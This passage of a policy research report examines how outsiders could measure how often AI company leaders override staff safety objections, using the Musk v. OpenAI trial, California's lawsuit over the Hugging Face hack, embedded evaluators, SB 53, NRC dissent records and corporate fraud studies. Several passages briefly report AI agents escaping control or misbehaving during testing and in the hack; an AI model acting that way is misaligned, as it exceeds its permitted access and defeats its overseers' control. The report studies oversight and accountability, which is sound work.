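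The trial also returned to Daniel Kokotajlo's June 2024 complaint that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but after The New York Times published the complaint, it acknowledged that Bing had run small tests in India with an early version of GPT-4 that the joint safety board had not reviewed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. The skipped review was already public in 2024, and the trial coverage connected it to the board's decision.

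None of this gives an analyst a clear case of an overridden objection to count. Microsoft ran its tests in India before the safety board had reviewed the model, so the reviewers had no chance to object beforehand. Skipping a review can therefore keep objections out of the count, much as fear of speaking does.

Testimony also showed that a letter OpenAI staff signed during the crisis was weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than it had seemed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. According to a news report reposted by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher at the company, told the jury she had signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati also backed Altman's return, despite her complaints, because she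 thought the company might fall apart. Two witnesses can't establish how many others had similar reasons, but their testimony shows that people could support his return while seriously doubting him.

### The limits of court evidence

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether these accounts were accurate. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit mission.

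Sworn testimony still deserves more weight than a podcast interview, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side can question them. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion," OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. A reporter who wanted only her criticism of OpenAI might not have asked. But witnesses can misremember events from several years earlier, and some had a personal stake in how those events were described. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati had founded a rival AI company.

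The judge also limited what the lawyers could explore, telling them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In US courts, companies can generally withhold confidential communications with their lawyers and ask a judge to seal trade secrets. Each side then chooses which of the remaining documents to present. The public saw the hundreds of pages that suited one side or the other, far fewer than the tens of thousands of documents WilmerHale examined in private.

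Trials have an advantage over press coverage because they can also reveal when leaders acted on safety concerns. A company accused of recklessness has a reason to produce an email in which its leaders agreed to delay a launch. What comes out depends on what the case is about. OpenAI won because Musk had waited too long to sue, and it didn't need to prove that its leaders listened to safety staff.

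Lawsuits also tend to follow harm, money or a personal conflict. Musk wanted OpenAI to return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, and he could afford years of litigation against former partners. An engineer who asked for another month of testing has nothing to sue over if the request was granted, and little if it was refused but she kept her job and the model caused no harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after a much more visible harm, the Hugging Face hack. His office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has tested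 the state's allegations.

OpenAI alone reported nearly twice as many incidents to the state as METR had found across several major developers. METR had documented 44 incidents of misbehaving agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference suggests how much an official inquiry can add, although the two counts use different definitions and METR's is older.

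Evidence of an incident doesn't establish whether anyone inside the company objected beforehand. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs before the hack that its agents were escaping. If an engineer pointed out those signs and leaders carried on testing, they overrode an objection, but if nobody noticed the signs, there was no objection to override. Internal messages could show which happened, though a settlement might keep them private. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

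### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

Outside investigators don't have to wait for a lawsuit, but they usually need the company's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its inquiry into the hack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises in July and August. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to examine more data and address limitations they had noted in earlier drafts.

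The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behavior and how OpenAI had put together the data it gave the investigators. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly.

The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or the effectiveness of its safeguards. It could establish in detail what the agents did, but it was not designed to find out whether an employee had warned about the test beforehand or how leaders had answered. The report therefore can't be used as evidence that nobody objected.

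OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. It had agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. METR could tell readers whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, and it stated that they had not, except where the report noted otherwise. This statement helps readers judge how much they may be missing.

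METR accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The investigators also knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they wrote that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Another thought it was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account. The second view is reasonable for the agents' behavior, since the investigators read the raw transcripts, but they had no comparable records of what OpenAI's staff and leaders said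 to one another.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyze training data. These researchers would also need staff messages, meeting minutes and a way to interview people in private to find out how leaders treated warnings.

### A published list of recommendations

An earlier METR review left a record closer to what someone studying objections would want. In 2025, METR examined OpenAI's method for testing how dangerous gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, could become if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI published which recommendations from METR and other reviewers it had applied, and why (METR, 2025).

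The recommendations came from outsiders, so they are not objections as this report uses the term. But a company could publish its answers to staff objections in the same form. If it included every objection, readers could count how many led to changes and how many the company refused, without relying on resignations or on favorable examples the press office chose.

METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to describe how the company followed up on a recommendation for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference to the draft. METR said the review process had not changed its conclusions. Still, comparing a plan before and after a request is one of the best ways to check whether the request changed anything, so keeping all drafts secret makes it hard to verify whether a company accommodated a request.

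According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside assessments have shaped the company's deployment decisions. Readers cannot check how much those assessments changed without seeing the earlier deployment plans.

### What embedded assessors may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators work with a company's internal systems and staff under agreed limits on publication. An evaluator already inside the company might hear about an objection before anyone resigns over it.

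Anthropic gave six METR employees employee-level access in late 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describe the terms of the Apollo agreement.

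| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Internal access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Models, data and records relevant to four agreed claims |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
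| Power over publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavorable but can limit the published evidence |
| Response to redactions | METR can question them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo faces an additional restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

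Suppose Apollo's staff hear credible accounts of ten overrides and ten accommodations but have no documents for any of them. OpenAI attests to eight of the accommodations and two of the overrides. Overrides would then make up 20 percent of the published accounts, although they made up 50 percent of the actual cases. This rule could therefore make overrides look too rare, the opposite of the usual bias in press coverage.

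Apollo's right to report a refusal would limit how far refusals could mislead readers. If Apollo disclosed that OpenAI had declined to attest to ten of the twenty accounts, readers could calculate that the override share was between 10 percent (2 of 20) and 60 percent (12 of 20). They could do so only if Apollo published the number of refusals and made clear that each one concerned an objection.

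Who talks to Apollo could also bias what it hears. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees whose objections leaders overrode would have more to fear from that rule than those whose objections leaders accepted, so they might decide not to call.

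Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI listed discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources assessors receive, depending on what each evaluation needs.

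Anthropic's terms are more likely to reveal objections, because METR can report on the company's practices and staff may approach it freely. But the exclusions could still hide an important dispute. The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had argued over model designs that would be harder to understand. A similar argument at Anthropic would involve model architecture, which METR can't see. Other assessors at Anthropic have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish.

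None of the announced assessments is designed to count objections. Apollo's four claims all concern how models behave or whether OpenAI would detect misbehavior. METR could ask Anthropic for a random sample of internal objections, which would avoid the bias of public cases, but the reported terms do not commit either organization to this. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose their own assessors, and Reuters reported that both had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

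### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the main state law that requires AI companies to create records of safety warnings. The version signed in September 2025 protects "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same danger might not. Other California laws protect workers more generally when they report suspected violations of the law.

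To be protected, a covered employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect conversations with reporters.

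Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who makes a report receives monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

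| Record | What it contains | Who receives it | Could it count accommodations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal channel | Reports and the company's responses | The person reporting, officers and directors | Yes, but the law doesn't require publication |
| Attorney general's annual report, from 2027 | Anonymized, aggregated information about employees' reports that the office has reviewed | The legislature and governor | Only for cases that reached the office, if it records outcomes |
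| Companies' incident reports | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |

The internal channel is the best of these sources because it keeps each warning and the company's response in the same file, whether leaders accepted or rejected the warning. A director, though not an outsider, could use it to calculate how often leaders override serious formal reports. That rate would still leave out concerns that staff raise informally.

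The attorney general's annual report will probably overrepresent overrides, since employees who get what they asked for inside the company have little reason to contact a state official. Suppose covered employees make 50 internal reports and leaders act on 35. If five of the 15 employees with rejected reports go to the attorney general and none of the other 35 do, every case the office reviews would be an override, even though leaders overrode 30 percent of internal reports.

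Because the attorney general will release only aggregated information, readers may not be able to tell which company a report concerned or what happened afterward. A rising total could mean that companies were rejecting more warnings or that more employees had heard about the law. The law doesn't require the attorney general's report to state how many people had first used an internal channel or how many companies had changed a decision, though both figures would make it more useful.

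### Decision records inside OpenAI

OpenAI probably has some of the figures that outsiders lack. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. The leaders make the final decision, which the board can reverse. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it would document the reports the group received and the group's decisions and reasoning.

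If OpenAI follows this practice, someone with access to the records could compare each recommendation with what leaders did. Accepted recommendations would be as easy to find as rejected ones. The number of times the group advised against a plan would be only a partial denominator, because it would cover only the group's own objections.

The records would still leave out a lot. An engineer may persuade her team to add a safeguard before the group meets, or the group may make a recommendation without recording that two of its members disagreed. The framework also concentrates on a few categories of severe harm, and the testers who felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 were raising a different kind of problem.

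Murati's testimony points to another gap, since a log of reviews omits any model that skipped review. An auditor would need to check the log against a list of every launch. Suppose OpenAI launched 40 models and updates, and the group reviewed 36 of them. It advised delaying six, and leaders overrode that advice twice, or 33 percent of the time. If the group would also have advised delaying the four launches it never saw, leaders would have gone ahead in six of the ten cases where it objected or would have objected.

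OpenAI could publish how many recommendations the group makes and how many the company's leaders reject without revealing anything about a particular model. But publishing these numbers might encourage leaders to settle disagreements before the group records its advice. That would lower the published rejection rate even if the leaders' decisions stayed the same.

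## What organisations that count internal dissent have found

An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thinks the agency has made a mistake can file a *differing professional opinion*. The agency numbers each filing and issues a decision on it, so someone with access to the files can count objections that never reached the press. Researchers have also studied company hotline records and estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected.

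### Formal dissent at the NRC

NRC staff should take a concern to their supervisor before filing a DPO, and an informal conversation is enough in the vast majority of cases, according to an NRC blog post (2014). They can also ask to see any manager, including the chairman.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes two formal processes. An employee who disagrees with a draft document she helped write or review can file a *non-concurrence*. If she disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted, she can file a *differing professional opinion* (DPO). A non-concurrence is more like an AI engineer's request for more testing before a launch, while a DPO is more like asking leaders to withdraw a released model.

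The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The license allowed a reactor to run for up to 10 days without one of its emergency diesel generators. One generator was badly damaged and would take much longer to repair, so the owner asked the NRC to extend the limit to 21 days and then to 62. The NRC agreed, and one or more of its staff filed differing professional opinions (DPOs). A panel reviews each DPO, and the filer can nominate one of the panel's members, but a senior manager makes the final decision. In this case the manager was the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which handles reactor licenses. A filer may therefore have to persuade the head of the office whose decision they dispute.

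The NRC received 28 DPOs between 2004 and November 2014. By then it had decided 24 of them, and one had been withdrawn. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* gives later figures for both processes.

| Year | DPOs | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |

That makes 82 filings in four years, at an agency that makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. The number of separate disputes may be smaller, because staff unhappy with the result of a non-concurrence can then file a DPO. Some filings may have little to do with safety, because under NRC rules from July 2023 staff can also file DPOs about administrative and corporate support issues related to the agency's mission.

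The number of filers who won is much harder to find. The NRC doesn't seem to publish a running tally of the cases it upheld in full or in part, and its 2014 post mentions 24 decisions but doesn't include how many favoured the filer.

For the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a panel read all 47 case files since 1994. Eight were differing professional opinions, and the other 39 were "differing professional views," a preliminary step that the panel recommended dropping. The panel looked for filers who deserved recognition and found 13, six of whom had already received it. It recommended awards for two of the other seven because their filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions.

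At least 2 of the 47 filings, or 4 percent, therefore changed a decision. The true figure could be much higher, because the panel was not trying to count reversals and other filings it praised may also have changed decisions. But not all 13 necessarily did, since an agency can reward a well-argued filing that it rejects. Even with a complete set of files, somebody would have to read each one and record the outcome to calculate an override rate.

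Filers also influence which files the public can read, because the NRC publishes summaries of its DPO decisions but releases the key records only if the filer asks. A filer who is angry about losing may want the full file made public, while one who won may prefer to let the matter rest. Someone who read only the full files would then overestimate the share of overrides. Filers who fear their managers might keep their cases private, which could push the bias the other way. Harrison recommended more openness about the outcome of every non-concurrence and DPO, which would make the filer's choice matter less.

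### What filers said about reprisal

For its 2014 assessment, the NRC surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there. Nine replied, and all nine said management had heard their views. Seven said the agency had fully considered those views, and six said they had received an award. These are good results, but the survey excluded filers who had left the agency.

A later internal study, which the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), was less encouraging. Many people who had used the two formal processes believed they had suffered for it, for example through lower performance ratings, exclusion from work or missed opportunities for promotion. The agency blacked out the exact figures because so few people had filed that readers might have worked out who gave which answer.

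Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published a leaked, unredacted copy of one page. He inferred from the percentages for the 2013 survey of DPO filers that nine people had answered, probably the same nine whose favorable answers the NRC had already published. The two sets of answers are compatible, since a filer can believe both that managers listened to her and that speaking up hurt her career, but the agency had volunteered only the favorable ones. Every result in the 2016 survey was either 0 or 100 percent, so Lochbaum acknowledged that it might have had only one respondent.

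The internal study measured what filers believed, and nobody established how often they were right. In 2010 the agency's inspector general found that several people's performance ratings had dropped just after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not confirm that the filings caused the drops. The study found about five reports of reprisal in three years. That count is uncertain because no office kept a central record and one complaint could pass through several offices. People who fear retaliation may also be afraid to report it.

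Surveys of the whole workforce gave a better idea of how many people might stay silent. In 2015, about 62 percent of NRC employees said they would be willing to use the formal processes, and about 15 percent said they would not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 percent feared negative consequences, which is about 12 percent of all employees. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers can't establish how many safety concerns went unraised.

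Politicians and officials relied on individual cases. At a hearing in June 2014, Senator Edward Markey said that a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff about systematic retaliation. An agency spokesman replied that a current division chief had once filed a formal objection, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Both accounts may be accurate, because an agency can punish some filers while others do well there.

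The process was still under discussion a decade later. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the NRC's culture with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, and part of one session was about how to improve DPOs.

### Why a high count can be good news

DPO filings at the NRC rose from 4 in 2016 to 11 in 2017. Staff may have had more to object to, or they may have become more confident that filing was worthwhile. Harrison concluded that the number could rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it did not measure how well the processes worked. He called disputes that staff settled in ordinary conversation "not measurable."

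Evidence from company hotlines suggests that a high count of internal reports is often a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for over half of the Fortune 500. The data showed how much information each report contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended.

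In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch found that companies whose employees made more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines, and to pay less when they did, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center. They concluded that a larger number of reports does not necessarily mean a company has more problems, and saw it as a sign that managers were trying to deal with problems early.

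Suppose two companies each have 100 problems in a year. At one, employees report 60 and managers fix 45, which leaves 55 that could end in a lawsuit. At the other, employees report 10 and managers fix 8, which leaves 92. The first company has six times as many complaints on file but a lower risk of lawsuits.

A company can also easily get a low count by not telling employees about its hotline or by making them uncomfortable about using it. In an article that NAVEX Global (2018) posted, the two researchers wrote that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. The article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

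The link between reports and lawsuits doesn't prove that reporting prevented lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were typically older and more profitable, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid trouble for other reasons. The sample also included only companies that had chosen to buy a reporting system. NAVEX Global sells these systems and benefits from the finding, although the study appeared in an academic journal.

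The same caution would apply if AI companies began publishing how many safety objections their staff raised. The count alone wouldn't show what share were overruled, since leaders can encourage hundreds of objections and reject nearly all of them.

### The fraud that Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addresses a problem much like the missing denominator. The number of known frauds depends on how many companies commit fraud and how likely each fraud is to come to light, and nobody knew either figure. The three economists used an accounting scandal to separate the two.

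In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke late that year, suspicion spread to Andersen's other clients. Andersen collapsed, and its clients had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, and reporters and investors also examined these companies more closely.

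Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen's collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred companies from fraud beforehand.

Suppose the same share of companies, *f*, had committed fraud among Andersen's former clients and among other companies. Let *d* be the normal chance that a fraud is detected. The share of other companies with a detected fraud is then *f* × *d*. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, the share among them is *f*. Dividing the first share by the second gives *d*, so we don't need to know *f* beforehand.

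Corrections to published accounts provide the most cases. Dyck and colleagues found 168, excluding clerical errors. Their published ratio implies that about 51 were among the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) and about 117 among the 2,404 other companies (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so only about a third of such cases would normally come to light. The researchers repeated the calculation for three other kinds of misconduct.

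| Kind of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, without clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 59 | 52% |

New auditors were best placed to find the misconduct in the first two rows of the table. Dyck and colleagues combined those rows and got a detection rate of 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45 percent). In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4 by 0.33 gives the paper's main result, that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year.

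That last step applies a detection rate for accounting misconduct to a wider group of frauds. Using the 47 percent rate for securities fraud lawsuits instead would give about 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues consider 47 percent too high because some of these lawsuits concern matters such as hidden price fixing, which a new auditor wouldn't necessarily discover. All the fraud cases are also allegations, since the companies settled before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

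### Was the scrutiny unrelated to guilt?

The method assumes that Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of their auditor, not because they were more likely to be guilty. If they had committed twice as much misconduct as other companies, the detection rate for corrected accounts would be 67 percent instead of 34 percent, and most cases would normally come to light.

Dyck and colleagues tested this first by comparing Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients never looked significantly worse. Earlier research had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, so they also checked large companies in Texas and found no significant difference. Finally, they repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and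 again found no significant difference.

These tests make the assumption plausible but can't prove it. Four of the eight measures count only misconduct that somebody detected, so they could have missed fraud that Andersen was unusually good at hiding. The other four are scores, calculated from a company's accounts, that only estimate how likely manipulation is.

The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which it probably didn't. About a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved too and may have been reluctant to expose past mistakes. Scrutiny of all companies also increased after Enron, which narrowed the gap in scrutiny between the two groups. Both problems would make the estimated detection rate too high, so 33 percent is an upper limit if the two groups were equally honest.

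The estimate has also changed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft of the paper, put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

### What comparable evidence from an AI company would look like

An AI company could keep a log like the NRC's, recording every objection staff raise, including in meetings, and what leaders did about each. The log would probably miss some objections, but researchers could estimate how many by comparing it with a second list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in the next catch.

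Suppose the log contains 60 objections, confidential interviews uncover 40, and 24 appear in both. The log contains 60 percent of the objections the interviews found. If it contains the same share of all objections, the total is 100. The method assumes that an objection in the log is no more likely than any other to come up in an interview. Memorable disputes would probably appear in both, which would make the estimate too low.

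An event like Andersen's collapse could provide another estimate if it exposed old disputes regardless of how they ended. This could happen if an outside evaluator used by several AI companies collapsed, and new evaluators then re-examined every past launch decision and read the internal messages about it. A legal order for all companies to hand over their launch records from a given year would also work. The Hugging Face hack led to an outside inquiry and a lawsuit, but it doesn't qualify because OpenAI came under scrutiny for what its own agents had done.

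Such an event could let outsiders estimate the relative visibility of overrides and accommodations, which they cannot do now. Suppose one company's records contained 40 overrides and 60 accommodations, and the press had previously reported 4 of the overrides and 1 of the accommodations. Overrides would then have had a 10 percent chance of becoming public and accommodations a 1.7 percent chance, so overrides were six times as visible. That ratio would be based on evidence, but it would be very rough because so few cases had been reported.

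Researchers could also interview a random sample of current and former staff in confidence, perhaps with the help of an embedded assessor. This would over-represent objections that several people made together. An objection made by ten people is about ten times as likely to come up as one made by a single person, so researchers should give it about a tenth of the weight.

Confidentiality would be hard to protect in a small group. A safety team may have only 20 members, and publishing that one of them reported retaliation could identify the person, as the NRC feared with its DPO filers. Researchers could combine answers from several companies, but readers could then no longer compare the companies.

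### Why the rates can't be carried over

Outsiders can't work out an AI company's override rate from the known overrides alone, because the rate also depends on the number of accommodations. Even if the one-third detection rate for fraud applied to overrides, so that 3 known overrides meant 9 in total, the override rate would be 50 percent with 9 accommodations and 10 percent with 81.

Overrides and frauds may also become public at different rates. Managers who commit fraud try to hide it from everyone, but employees usually know immediately when leaders reject their objections, and can tell others. But auditors, regulators and lawyers have professional or financial reasons to look for fraud, while few people are paid to look for overridden safety objections. The share of overrides that become public could therefore be well above or below a third.

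Hotline reports are a poor guide to AI safety disputes for a different reason. Stubben and Welch describe reports about matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where a reviewer can often establish whether somebody broke a rule. But when a researcher says a model needs another month of testing, leaders may accept all her facts and still disagree about the risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest comparison to an AI company, because its staff raise technical objections about dangerous technology. But it is a public regulator whose employees have federal whistleblower protections and, in many cases, a union agreement that forbids retaliation for filing a differing professional opinion. These protections may make its staff more willing to object than AI researchers are. Its managers may also find it easier to agree, because the agency doesn't lose customers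 to a rival when it delays a decision.

Even an audit of one AI company wouldn't reveal the rate at another. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have different leaders and may hear different kinds of objections.
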